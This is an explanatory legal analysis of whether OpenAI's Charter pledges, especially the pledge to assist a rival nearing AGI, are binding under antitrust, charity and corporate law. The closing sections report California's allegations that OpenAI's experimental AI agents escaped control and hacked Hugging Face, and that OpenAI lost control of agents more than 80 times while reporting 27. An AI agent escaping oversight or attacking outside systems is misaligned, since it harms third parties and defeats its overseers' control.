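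OpenAI's leaders once outlined a plan that might satisfy both promises. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested that major governments could set up a project for many existing developers to join, or that developers could agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year. An international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would inspect the most powerful projects, require audits and restrict deployment. A joint project could keep the computers and researchers in one place while several governments shared control. The three men admitted that they did not yet know how to design the public oversight they wanted, which is the hardest part because inspectors can check whether a model is safe without having any say over who benefits from it.

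The promises are compatible if OpenAI's help is limited, or if people outside the project can overrule its leaders. OpenAI could easily reconcile the power clause with lending a rival computers for two years, under a contract that lets outside inspectors into both companies and requires several governments to approve any deployment. Selling itself for shares in a rival whose founder appoints the board would be much harder to reconcile with the clause. OpenAI would also have to obtain terms such as inspection and government approval early, because the leaders of a laboratory that already has AGI have little reason to accept new limits.

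Even with good terms, the pledge reduces danger largely by letting the leading laboratory get far enough ahead to slow down, but a large lead is a form of concentrated power.

### The pledge under European law

The same tension appears in competition law. In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Hua and Belfield analyse the pledge, which they call the "Assist Clause", under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. It applies to American companies if their conduct affects the EU. The European Commission can order companies to end an illegal agreement and fine them up to 10% of their worldwide annual turnover, even if they never carried out the agreement.

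OpenAI's promise is probably lawful by itself, because a company that decides alone has not agreed anything with a competitor. Hua and Belfield see a risk if other laboratories publish similar pledges in response. In a shipping case that ended in 2016, the Commission took the preliminary view that container lines had broken the rules by publicly announcing future price rises, although they had no direct agreement. Competitors can use such announcements to predict how a company will behave. Hua and Belfield therefore advise OpenAI not to persuade competitors to copy its pledge. But matching pledges from every leading laboratory would probably do more to calm a race than a pledge from OpenAI alone.

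The legal risk grows once OpenAI starts to carry out the pledge, and it varies with the method.

| Way of carrying out the pledge | Hua and Belfield's assessment |
|---|---|
| The rival buys OpenAI | Merger review, if the companies' turnover is large enough |
| The rival buys only OpenAI's advanced AI work | Same review, but less risk if the businesses overlap in fewer markets |
| The two form a joint venture | Merger review if the venture is a lasting, independent business; otherwise Article 101 |
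| OpenAI slows its own research | Lawful if it acts alone; risky if the two discuss timing or method |
| OpenAI moves its researchers to safety work | As above, but easier to defend because customers may benefit |
| OpenAI dismisses staff and the rival hires them | Risky if the companies planned it together |
| OpenAI lends computing power | Risky if OpenAI can then no longer compete; easier to defend if it improves the rival's research |

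Hua and Belfield consider two defences for joint research. One is an EU regulation that automatically exempts some research agreements. In the version they analysed, companies improving an existing technology could not use the exemption if their combined market share exceeded 25%. For a product that created an entirely new market, the exemption covered the research and the first seven years of sales, as long as the companies did not limit output or eliminate competition in innovation. The Commission replaced this version in 2023, so some details may now differ.

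The other defence is Article 101(3), which permits a restrictive agreement if the companies prove that it brings real benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restrictions are necessary, and that enough competition survives. A safer, better-tested AI could count as a benefit, but OpenAI would need evidence that racing makes AI more dangerous, whereas competition authorities normally assume that rivalry improves products. It would also have to explain why a milder measure, such as outside audits, would not have been enough. Hua and Belfield think OpenAI could more easily prove ordinary savings, such as those from combining two teams with different skills.

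The condition that competition must survive creates what they call a "catch-22". The more competitors stay outside the agreement, the more likely it is to be legal, but the less it does to end the race. They recommend a compromise in which enough laboratories cooperate to calm the race while viable competitors stay outside. This could be dangerous if one of those competitors is careless. In the earlier three-laboratory example, the careless laboratory accounted for 5 of the 12.5 percentage points of risk that remained after B helped A.

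They also recommend cooperating early, because a deal harms competition more when both companies are close to launching their own products. OpenAI designed its pledge for that late stage. The closer OpenAI is to building AGI, the more its withdrawal might reduce the pressure to race, but the harder it would be to defend an agreement to withdraw under competition law.

### The pledge under American law

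Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the reason for them. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a court could treat a joint pause in AI development as a limit on output.

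Felstead, who also wrote *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies this to Alaga and Schuett's proposal for coordinated pausing. A laboratory that pauses on its own runs little legal risk, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. A formal contract to pause together carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still halt another's work. The commitments, checks and penalties that make a pause effective would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

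A court might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because AI's worst risks fall on people who are not party to any sale. An AI pause could also be narrower than the engineers' rule if it covered only models that failed a safety test and ended once they passed.

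David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe ultimately increase output and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. This doctrine lets companies accept restrictions that a legitimate joint project reasonably needs. His argument is stronger when such a project exists. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from joint investment in safety research by companies that set their own timetables.

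### A halt, safety research or a merger

OpenAI would take the least legal risk by halting its own research without talking to the rival, because there would be no agreement for either law to prohibit. But a silent halt would fulfil only half the pledge, since OpenAI would not be assisting the rival, and it could not ask for audits or slower development in return. The rival would have one fewer competitor, and nobody would gain new control over it.

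Help with safety research looks more promising. For example, OpenAI and the rival could share ways of detecting deceptive behaviour and still decide separately when to release their models. American courts would probably apply the rule of reason to such sharing. Testing the rival's unreleased models is riskier, because the testers might learn about the rival's research plans. Hua and Belfield would rather have an independent body do the testing. If only a competitor has the necessary skill, they recommend strict limits on what the companies share and how they use it.

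The companies must also avoid agreeing on how much safety is enough. The Commission fined carmakers the equivalent of about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhaust technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required, according to Clubic. If OpenAI promised to stop building its own models as part of the deal, a court could again treat that as a limit on output.

A full merger falls under separate rules. Section 7 of the US Clayton Act bars mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and the European Commission reviews large mergers under the EU Merger Regulation. The authorities might consider a merger more fairly than a bare agreement to pause, because they would study its likely effects before deciding. They would still be unlikely to welcome a merger of two of the three leading laboratories. If the other laboratory were Anthropic, the deal would also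 make Microsoft, Google and Amazon investors in the same company.

Merger review could also take too long. Merging companies generally have to operate independently until the authorities finish their review, which can take more than a year in a difficult case. A review that long would use up much of the two years in the Charter's example, and agreeing to stop competing in the meantime would be legally risky.

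### The 2026 debate over an exemption

American companies had little official guidance on these questions in 2026. Aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a replacement, but they had not issued one by July. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, argued in its comments that collaboration in AI can strengthen competition. Lawfare reported in March that Anthropic had asked for clearer rules.

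On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed that laboratories in democratic countries agree on common limits. These limits might require a model with a certain dangerous ability to pass set safety checks before further development, or cap the computing power used in training. He wrote in a footnote that such an agreement might need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed variations of his request within hours.

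Altman soon added that OpenAI did not need to "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting to earn public confidence. He mentioned independent auditors and "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe, which OpenAI now prepares before its most important training runs. Each laboratory can adopt these measures alone, so he was not claiming that competitors may lawfully agree to slow down, and he left open whether OpenAI could carry out the assist pledge without an exemption. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had already spent several weeks working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

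Officials were mostly sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open, and said on 17 September that the government was considering whether to update its 2014 guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks. He offered to meet any leading laboratory with a concern, but said none had asked. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October, AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

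David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the companies' request for an antitrust waiver a pretext for building a cartel. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies feared that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Their concern closely matches the Charter's clause on concentration of power, since the companies asking for permission to coordinate would gain most from weaker competition.

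Former antitrust officials Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter argued that existing law is sufficient. Kanter said it already allows genuine cooperation on safety and security. That helps companies that want to share information about a vulnerability, but not those that want to slow down together. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the 2014 guidance covers technical information about threats and does not settle whether competitors may coordinate release dates or the pace of development.

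Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini have since filed a proposed class action over such coordination. They accuse the four developers of agreeing to slow down and so reducing the value of paid subscriptions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They date the coordination to July, when the leading laboratories signed a statement about the competitive pressure against slowing down alone. The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and public support for a slowdown may not be enough to prove it.

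With new federal guidance, companies would know when the Justice Department and the FTC intend to act, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still bring such lawsuits, and plaintiffs who win can collect triple damages. Only Congress could grant a full exemption. Felstead would prefer a law that requires developers to stop when their models cross set danger thresholds, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. Such a law would also fit the power clause better than a private agreement, since elected lawmakers would set the conditions for stopping.

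Without a new law, OpenAI could use the Justice Department's business-review process, in which the department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a planned collaboration. OpenAI could agree on a limited safety programme with a likely rival and submit the plan well before either company is close to AGI.

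## What legal force the Charter has

Setting up a programme like that would be OpenAI's choice, unless the law obliges it to keep the assist pledge. In American law, a public promise usually creates no such duty. A company can make a promise binding by putting it in a contract, which the other party can enforce in court. It can also write the promise into its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates a corporation and states its purpose. A regulator can make the promise a condition of letting a deal go ahead. People who reasonably relied on a promise and lost money can sometimes sue, but it is hard to imagine an AI developer planning its business around help from OpenAI.

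OpenAI published the Charter voluntarily, and nobody promised anything in return. Any legal force it has must therefore come from other documents that name it or repeat parts of it.

### The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation

OpenAI filed the nonprofit's first certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015, more than two years before it published the Charter. A copy is included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit sent to California's registry of charities. The nonprofit's specific purpose at the time was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. In the certificate, OpenAI also undertook to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". News reports that a "founding charter" required OpenAI to open-source its technology probably refer to this line, but "seek to" and "when applicable" make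 it much weaker than a requirement.

On 23 April 2020, OpenAI filed a later version of the certificate, quoted in *Not for Private Gain*, that replaced the original purpose with the Charter's mission, almost word for word. This gave the mission legal force two years after OpenAI published the Charter, but it did not make the two promises part of the nonprofit's purpose.

A charitable purpose constrains a charity and the people who control it. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Delaware's Supreme Court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals exceeds the charity's legal powers.

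The purpose clause commits OpenAI to a goal and leaves the method to its directors. If OpenAI kept racing a rival that was close to AGI, a court could intervene where the race clearly endangered the goal of AGI that benefits everyone. The court would be judging how dangerous the race was, not whether OpenAI had broken its pledge to assist the rival. Directors who honestly believed OpenAI would build the safer system would have a strong defence.

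The directors can also change the certificate, because the bylaws in the 2017 filing let the nonprofit's members vote on amendments, and the directors are the only members. The directors have less freedom with the nonprofit's assets, which OpenAI "irrevocably dedicated" to its stated purposes in 2015. The attorneys general could object if the directors tried to use them for something else.

### The operating agreement of the for-profit subsidiary

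OpenAI came closest to making the Charter binding through the operating agreement of its capped-profit subsidiary, the contract that governed that subsidiary. Under one clause, the subsidiary's duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Not For Private Gain (2025), the campaign behind the open letter, quoted this clause to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in May 2025. OpenAI had published the clause on its website, but not the full agreement.

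The agreement bound the subsidiary, its managers, its investors and its employees. Rivals and the public were not parties, so a laboratory hoping for OpenAI's help probably could not have sued under it.

The clause gave good protection to managers who wanted to keep the pledge. If they had cancelled a valuable product to help a rival that was close to AGI, and an investor had sued over the lost profit, they could have answered that the investor had agreed to put the Charter first.

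It is less clear whether anyone could have used the clause to force unwilling managers to help. OpenAI wrote of a "duty" to the Charter's principles, which implies more than permission. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an article from the newsletter Obsolete, describes the clause as a legally binding obligation on management. Not For Private Gain argued that the attorneys general could enforce it. The subsidiary had taken on the nonprofit's duties by contract, the nonprofit fully controlled the subsidiary, and the attorneys general supervise the nonprofit's directors. The attorneys general could therefore take those directors to court for letting the subsidiary ignore the Charter.

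That argument would have worked well against an open violation, such as a decision to put profit above the Charter, but it is weaker for the assist pledge. A judge would have had to decide whether a rival was "value-aligned" and how close it was to AGI, and then choose a form of help that OpenAI had left to case-by-case agreements. Courts rarely order a company to make a deal whose terms nobody has settled. A judge might at most have told the directors to consider the pledge in good faith. According to *Not for Private Gain*, Altman also described the pledge modestly, saying that nonprofit control allowed OpenAI to stop competing with another organisation and assist it.

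### The agreements of October 2025

The operating agreement stopped protecting the Charter when the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation. OpenAI acknowledged in May 2025 that the new company would have to consider both shareholders and the mission.

Not For Private Gain pointed out that the nonprofit could not solve this problem by dismissing directors, because their replacements would have the same divided duty. It asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI write a primary duty to the mission and the Charter into the new company's certificate. OpenAI's lawyers defended the plan in a 2025 letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, titled *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*. They accused a separate group of petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus.

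The attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead after obtaining a list of concessions, one of which concerned the Charter. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, OpenAI Group "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". (PBC stands for public benefit corporation.)

On a narrow reading, OpenAI only has to keep the Charter on its website. On a broader reading, OpenAI Group must also use the Charter's principles. The broader reading makes more sense, because OpenAI had already published the Charter for seven years and a promise to leave it online would have given California very little. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) quotes a lawyer in the office of Delaware's attorney general calling the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".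 But a company can use principles to guide its decisions without having a legal duty to carry out every commitment in them.

The nonprofit signed the memorandum, but OpenAI Group is not a party to it. If OpenAI Group abandoned the Charter, California would have to make its claim against the nonprofit, which could then replace the company's directors. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum has no expiry date, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent.

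Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced a statement of no objection the next day. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the commitment more strongly, saying it includes OpenAI Group "using the principles" in the Charter to execute the mission. But Not For Private Gain (2026) cites the corresponding paragraph of the statement itself as the source of a duty to publish the Charter, so the formal wording may be closer to California's.

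OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, filed on 28 October, makes the mission the company's stated public benefit. Not For Private Gain says the certificate omits the assist pledge, and argues that the pledge would have to be there to bind the company legally. That is slightly too strict, because OpenAI Group could also bind itself by contract, for instance with the nonprofit. Five months earlier, the campaign had asked for the Charter to go into the certificate. The attorneys general settled for less, which suggests that the memorandum did not make all of the Charter's promises legal duties.

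Calling the pledge "enforceable" would therefore be misleading. Not For Private Gain lists the commitment as having survived the restructuring, which is true in the sense that OpenAI has committed to the Charter again. California could probably force OpenAI to publish the Charter, and it might persuade a court that OpenAI must use the Charter's principles in good faith. A court is much less likely to order OpenAI to assist a particular rival.

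### Who can change the Charter

The memorandum contains no procedure for amending the Charter. OpenAI Group needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines, but the list of changes that need approval does not include changes to the Charter. The nonprofit must also give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in the mission "as set out in the PBC Delaware charter". The "PBC Delaware charter" is the company's certificate of incorporation, so the notice rule does not cover edits to the 2018 Charter.

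The better reading of the memorandum is that California bargained for the Charter as it stood in October 2025, though a court might still allow minor updates. Bonta relied on information OpenAI gave him during his review when he agreed not to object, and the Charter online at the time included both promises. OpenAI might argue that it can rewrite the Charter whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the result at the same web address, because the memorandum identifies the Charter by that address and does not attach a copy. But that reading would make the commitment almost worthless.

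| Document | Date | Does the Charter appear? | Who is bound? | Who can change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's original certificate | December 2015 | No | The nonprofit and its directors | The nonprofit's directors |
| The Charter | April 2018 | It is the Charter | Nobody, by itself | OpenAI, subject to its 2025 commitments |
| Subsidiary's operating agreement | In force until October 2025 | Yes, its principles rank above profit | The subsidiary, its managers, investors and employees | Unclear, since OpenAI did not publish the full agreement |
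| Nonprofit's amended certificate | April 2020 | Its mission is the nonprofit's purpose | The nonprofit and its directors | The nonprofit's directors |
| California's memorandum | 27 October 2025 | Yes, OpenAI Group will publish it | The nonprofit | The nonprofit and the attorney general together |
| Delaware's statement of no objection | 28 October 2025 | Yes, as principles for OpenAI Group | OpenAI, through conditions for the attorney general's non-objection | No procedure announced |
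| OpenAI Group's certificate | 28 October 2025 | The mission does, but the assist pledge does not | OpenAI Group and its directors | The company under Delaware law; the nonprofit must approve a change to the mission |

### What directors owe on safety and security

On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This duty could apply to the pledge. The attorneys general required OpenAI to put the duty in the company's certificate of incorporation.

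OpenAI put the pledge to assist a rival under "Long-term safety" in the Charter and said it was concerned that a race might leave no time for precautions. This is a strong argument for treating a decision about the pledge as a safety issue. The rule on safety issues would then bar the directors from refusing to help a rival because the share price would fall. They could still refuse because they thought the rival was careless, or that humanity would be better off if OpenAI stayed in the race.

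OpenAI could argue that leaving a market or merging with a competitor is business strategy, which would let the directors take profit into account. Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". That interpretation could determine whether the directors may weigh shareholders' interests against the pledge at all.

The promise about concentration of power is less likely to fall under the safety rule, because OpenAI placed it under "Broadly distributed benefits". A model secretly loyal to one executive would clearly be a security problem, but a lawful contract giving one government exclusive use of OpenAI's best model would be harder to classify. If the directors treated it as an ordinary sale, they could weigh the revenue against the mission. Not For Private Gain also called it regrettable that the rule does not explicitly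 cover lobbying, another way for a company to gain power.

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct authority to slow OpenAI down. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's risk thresholds. A separate contract between the nonprofit and OpenAI Group is supposed to give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested two delays.

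The committee could use these powers to carry out part of the pledge, for example by holding back a model while a rival finished its safety tests. But halting a release would not stop OpenAI from training the next model, and the memorandum does not mention any power to make OpenAI lend a rival its staff or computers. OpenAI Group would need the nonprofit's written approval to merge, and the nonprofit would have to give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control.

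The attorneys general also set conditions on who makes these decisions:

- The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board but not on OpenAI Group's. He can attend the company's board meetings as an observer.
- Within a year of the restructuring, at least one more director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no interest that could compromise their judgment. The company's own board decides who meets this standard.
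- Directors who sit on both boards must have annual training on the different duties they owe.

These conditions are useful, but most of the nonprofit's directors still sit on the company's board too. A director who voted on the nonprofit's board to help a rival might then have to defend the cost on the company's board. The mission-only rule removes much of this conflict if both boards treat the decision as a safety issue. Otherwise, the same person would weigh shareholders' money on the company's board but have no duty to consider it on the nonprofit's.

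### Evidence of the mission or a policy OpenAI may revise

Even if the Charter does not bind OpenAI directly, it can help a court interpret a document that does. The nonprofit's purpose is that AGI should benefit all of humanity, and people can reasonably disagree about what this means. The Charter's clause on concentration of power suggests that OpenAI meant more than material gain.

According to *Not for Private Gain*, Delaware courts consider outside evidence of what a certificate means only if its text is ambiguous. Californian courts also consider such evidence when it supports a meaning the words could reasonably have. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's stricter rule would probably apply to its certificate even in a Californian court. OpenAI's lawyers could then argue that "benefits all of humanity" is broad but not ambiguous, so a judge has no need to read the Charter.

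If a court did look at the Charter, it would have good reasons to take it seriously. OpenAI wrote it two years before the 2020 version of the certificate, and both documents state the mission in nearly the same words. OpenAI also ranked the Charter's principles above profit in the subsidiary's operating agreement. In 2018 Altman said OpenAI had made the Charter public "so the public would hold us accountable to that". This shows that he wanted people to rely on the Charter, although public accountability is not the same as a legal right to sue.

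On the opposing view, the Charter is a policy for pursuing the mission, and directors may revise that policy when circumstances change. The memorandum supports this view, since it describes the Charter as principles for executing the mission and keeps the mission itself in the company's certificate. Directors might even have a duty to depart from the Charter. If a rival met the pledge's conditions and then began to cut corners, helping it could endanger the mission, and the nonprofit's directors could not justify that help by citing a promise from 2018.

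The argument from evidence is stronger for the power clause than for the assist pledge. The power clause helps explain what a good outcome for humanity would be, so it bears on what the purpose means. The pledge is only one method of reaching that outcome, so a court could take it into account and still let the directors decide when to stop competing.

OpenAI can probably revise the Charter if its directors have a good reason connected with the mission. They might, for example, replace the two-year forecast with a safety test. Deleting the pledge to assist a rival in order to reassure investors would be much harder to defend, since the nonprofit's directors owe their duties to the mission and California relied on the existing text. OpenAI omitted the pledge from its 2026 principles, but according to Not For Private Gain, the Charter was still online in September with the pledge included.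 If OpenAI leaves the Charter online while running the company by the newer principles, it will satisfy the narrow reading of the memorandum but arguably breach the broader one.

### The planned share sale

Not For Private Gain cites reports that OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. American securities law generally requires a company to disclose material risks in its prospectus, the document describing the offer to investors. A promise to stop competing when a rival nears AGI is an obvious risk to shareholders. Disclosing it clearly would protect OpenAI, much as the old operating agreement did, by making it harder for shareholders to complain later if the company kept its promise. It would not give a rival or the public a right to the promised help.

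A sale could also weaken the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, but shareholders can remove up to a third of them in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain. If every share carries one vote, the nonprofit's 26% stake means that holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to support a removal it opposed. If new shares reduced its stake to 20%, about 83% would be enough. Directors who wanted to honour the pledge at great cost to shareholders would then be somewhat easier to remove.

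## Who can enforce the promises

The directors of the OpenAI Foundation are best placed to make OpenAI Group keep its promises, because they can replace the company's directors without going to court. Most other people who want to enforce the Charter need standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. People without standing can only publicise a breach and hope this changes OpenAI's behaviour.

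### The Foundation's board

In its revised plan of May 2025, OpenAI said the nonprofit would be able to remove the company's directors "at any time, for any reason" (quoted in Dorff and Whitmer, 2025, *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*). If OpenAI Group refused to help a rival that clearly qualified, or sold one government exclusive use of a model that could help it escape elections, the Foundation's board could dismiss the directors responsible and appoint others to reverse the decision. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the Foundation has this control for as long as it holds a special class of shares, which only its own board can decide to give up.

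Another provision in the memorandum could help enforce the assist pledge. OpenAI Group must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and models it reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. OpenAI counts helping others build safe AGI as fulfilling its mission, so the board could try to send company researchers to work on a rival's safety problems. OpenAI Group would have good grounds to object, because the clause does not mention rivals and any access to advanced research must preserve the value of the company's intellectual property, which is difficult if the research will be shared with a competitor.

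Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment that critics of the company published a year after the restructuring. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI. If the board decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano would need four of the other nine to vote with them. Ebrahim finds it hard to see how directors who sit on both boards could oversee themselves. Not For Private Gain argues that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire would do little except protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

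OpenAI appointed Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. The *Report Card* calls this the bare minimum and suspects a public relations move, since it came during the uproar over the Hugging Face attack. The timing does look reactive, but Christiano is a good match for the new, independent director with relevant expertise that Not For Private Gain had asked for in November 2025. He would be useful in a decision about the assist pledge, because the board would have to judge how careful a rival was. OpenAI had also added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards in July.

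The Foundation also has its own money at stake. At the $852 billion valuation of May 2026, a 26% holding was worth about $220 billion. If keeping the assist pledge halved OpenAI's value, the Foundation would lose about $110 billion that it could have spent on charity. It will also receive extra shares if OpenAI's share value grows at least tenfold within 15 years of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when the public needs caution.

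Some directors have personal investments that could affect their judgment. About two months after the restructuring, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares, according to the *Report Card*. If OpenAI stopped training large models, it would need fewer chips, and those shares might fall. Owning the shares doesn't prove that anyone acted improperly. Obsolete reported in 2025 that OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, whose company Sierra does business with OpenAI, had promised to stay out of decisions in which he has a conflict. But a decision to stop competing would affect so many of OpenAI's partners that it might be hard to find enough directors without a conflict.

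The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, and Kolter has since testified that his committee formally requested two delays. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen therefore went too far when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. But the dismissal was the board's one serious attempt to use its power over management, and Altman's return within days is the best evidence of how weak that power can be.

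The committee can also act only on what it knows. California alleges, in a lawsuit described below, that OpenAI didn't learn it had lost control of its agents in July 2026 until Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. Part-time directors can't stop what the company's own managers missed, which is why Not For Private Gain calls for the committee to have full-time staff and outside experts.

### The attorneys general of California and Delaware

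State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice. An attorney general does not have to show a personal loss to sue. Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA, said in the 80,000 Hours interview *Judge plants a legal time bomb under OpenAI* (2025) that a judge could appoint a "special interest party" to take up the public's case if the judge thought an attorney general was failing to act for political reasons.

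The attorneys general could sue the Foundation for breaking the 2025 agreements, or accuse its directors of neglecting their duty to the mission. Not For Private Gain argues that they could also step in if the Foundation's directors failed to remove company directors who were undermining the mission. But charity law gives them power over the Foundation, not the company. Before the final terms were known, Dorff and Whitmer warned that the attorneys general might be supervising a body that could not carry out their decisions. The Foundation's approval rights over safety decisions only partly solve this problem.

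California also has a right to meet OpenAI Group's senior managers every quarter and members of the Foundation's strategy committee twice a year. Bonta could use these meetings to ask how OpenAI would decide that a rival had met the pledge's condition, and whether it had ever assessed a rival this way. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review changes that require advance notice, such as a change of control. The Foundation would therefore not have to pay for advice on whether Anthropic was close to AGI.

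An attorney general could probably get at most a court order requiring OpenAI to consider the pledge to assist a rival. The clause on concentration of power would be difficult to enforce because some of the deals most likely to concentrate power are secret, and a state official has no automatic right to read a classified contract between OpenAI and the Pentagon.

Bonta also has economic reasons to be lenient with the company. In the memorandum's first clause, OpenAI promises to keep its headquarters in California. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that found the state had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Forcing OpenAI to stop competing would put some of that money at risk.

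### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, after his office had questioned it for almost two years. In December 2024 a deputy wrote to ask how OpenAI planned to transfer the nonprofit's assets and what they were worth (CalMatters' *California is investigating OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit company* (2025)). When Bonta accepted the restructuring in October 2025, he said he had secured concessions that ensured OpenAI would prioritise safety (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). In September 2026 he opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. At the end of that month he served a subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into OpenAI's security incidents (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)).

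On 16 November Bonta filed the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against the Foundation and OpenAI Group. He accuses them of creating a public nuisance and breaking California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says OpenAI knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight and misled the public about it (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). OpenAI had assured people that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped.

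He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). No court has tested the lawsuit's allegations. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

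The suit concerns how OpenAI tests its models, which has little to do with whether it would help a rival. But it is relevant to the Charter because Bonta sued under laws that apply directly to OpenAI Group, so he doesn't need the Foundation's directors to act on his behalf or a judge to interpret the memorandum. If OpenAI made false public claims about keeping the Charter, he could try suing under the same laws.

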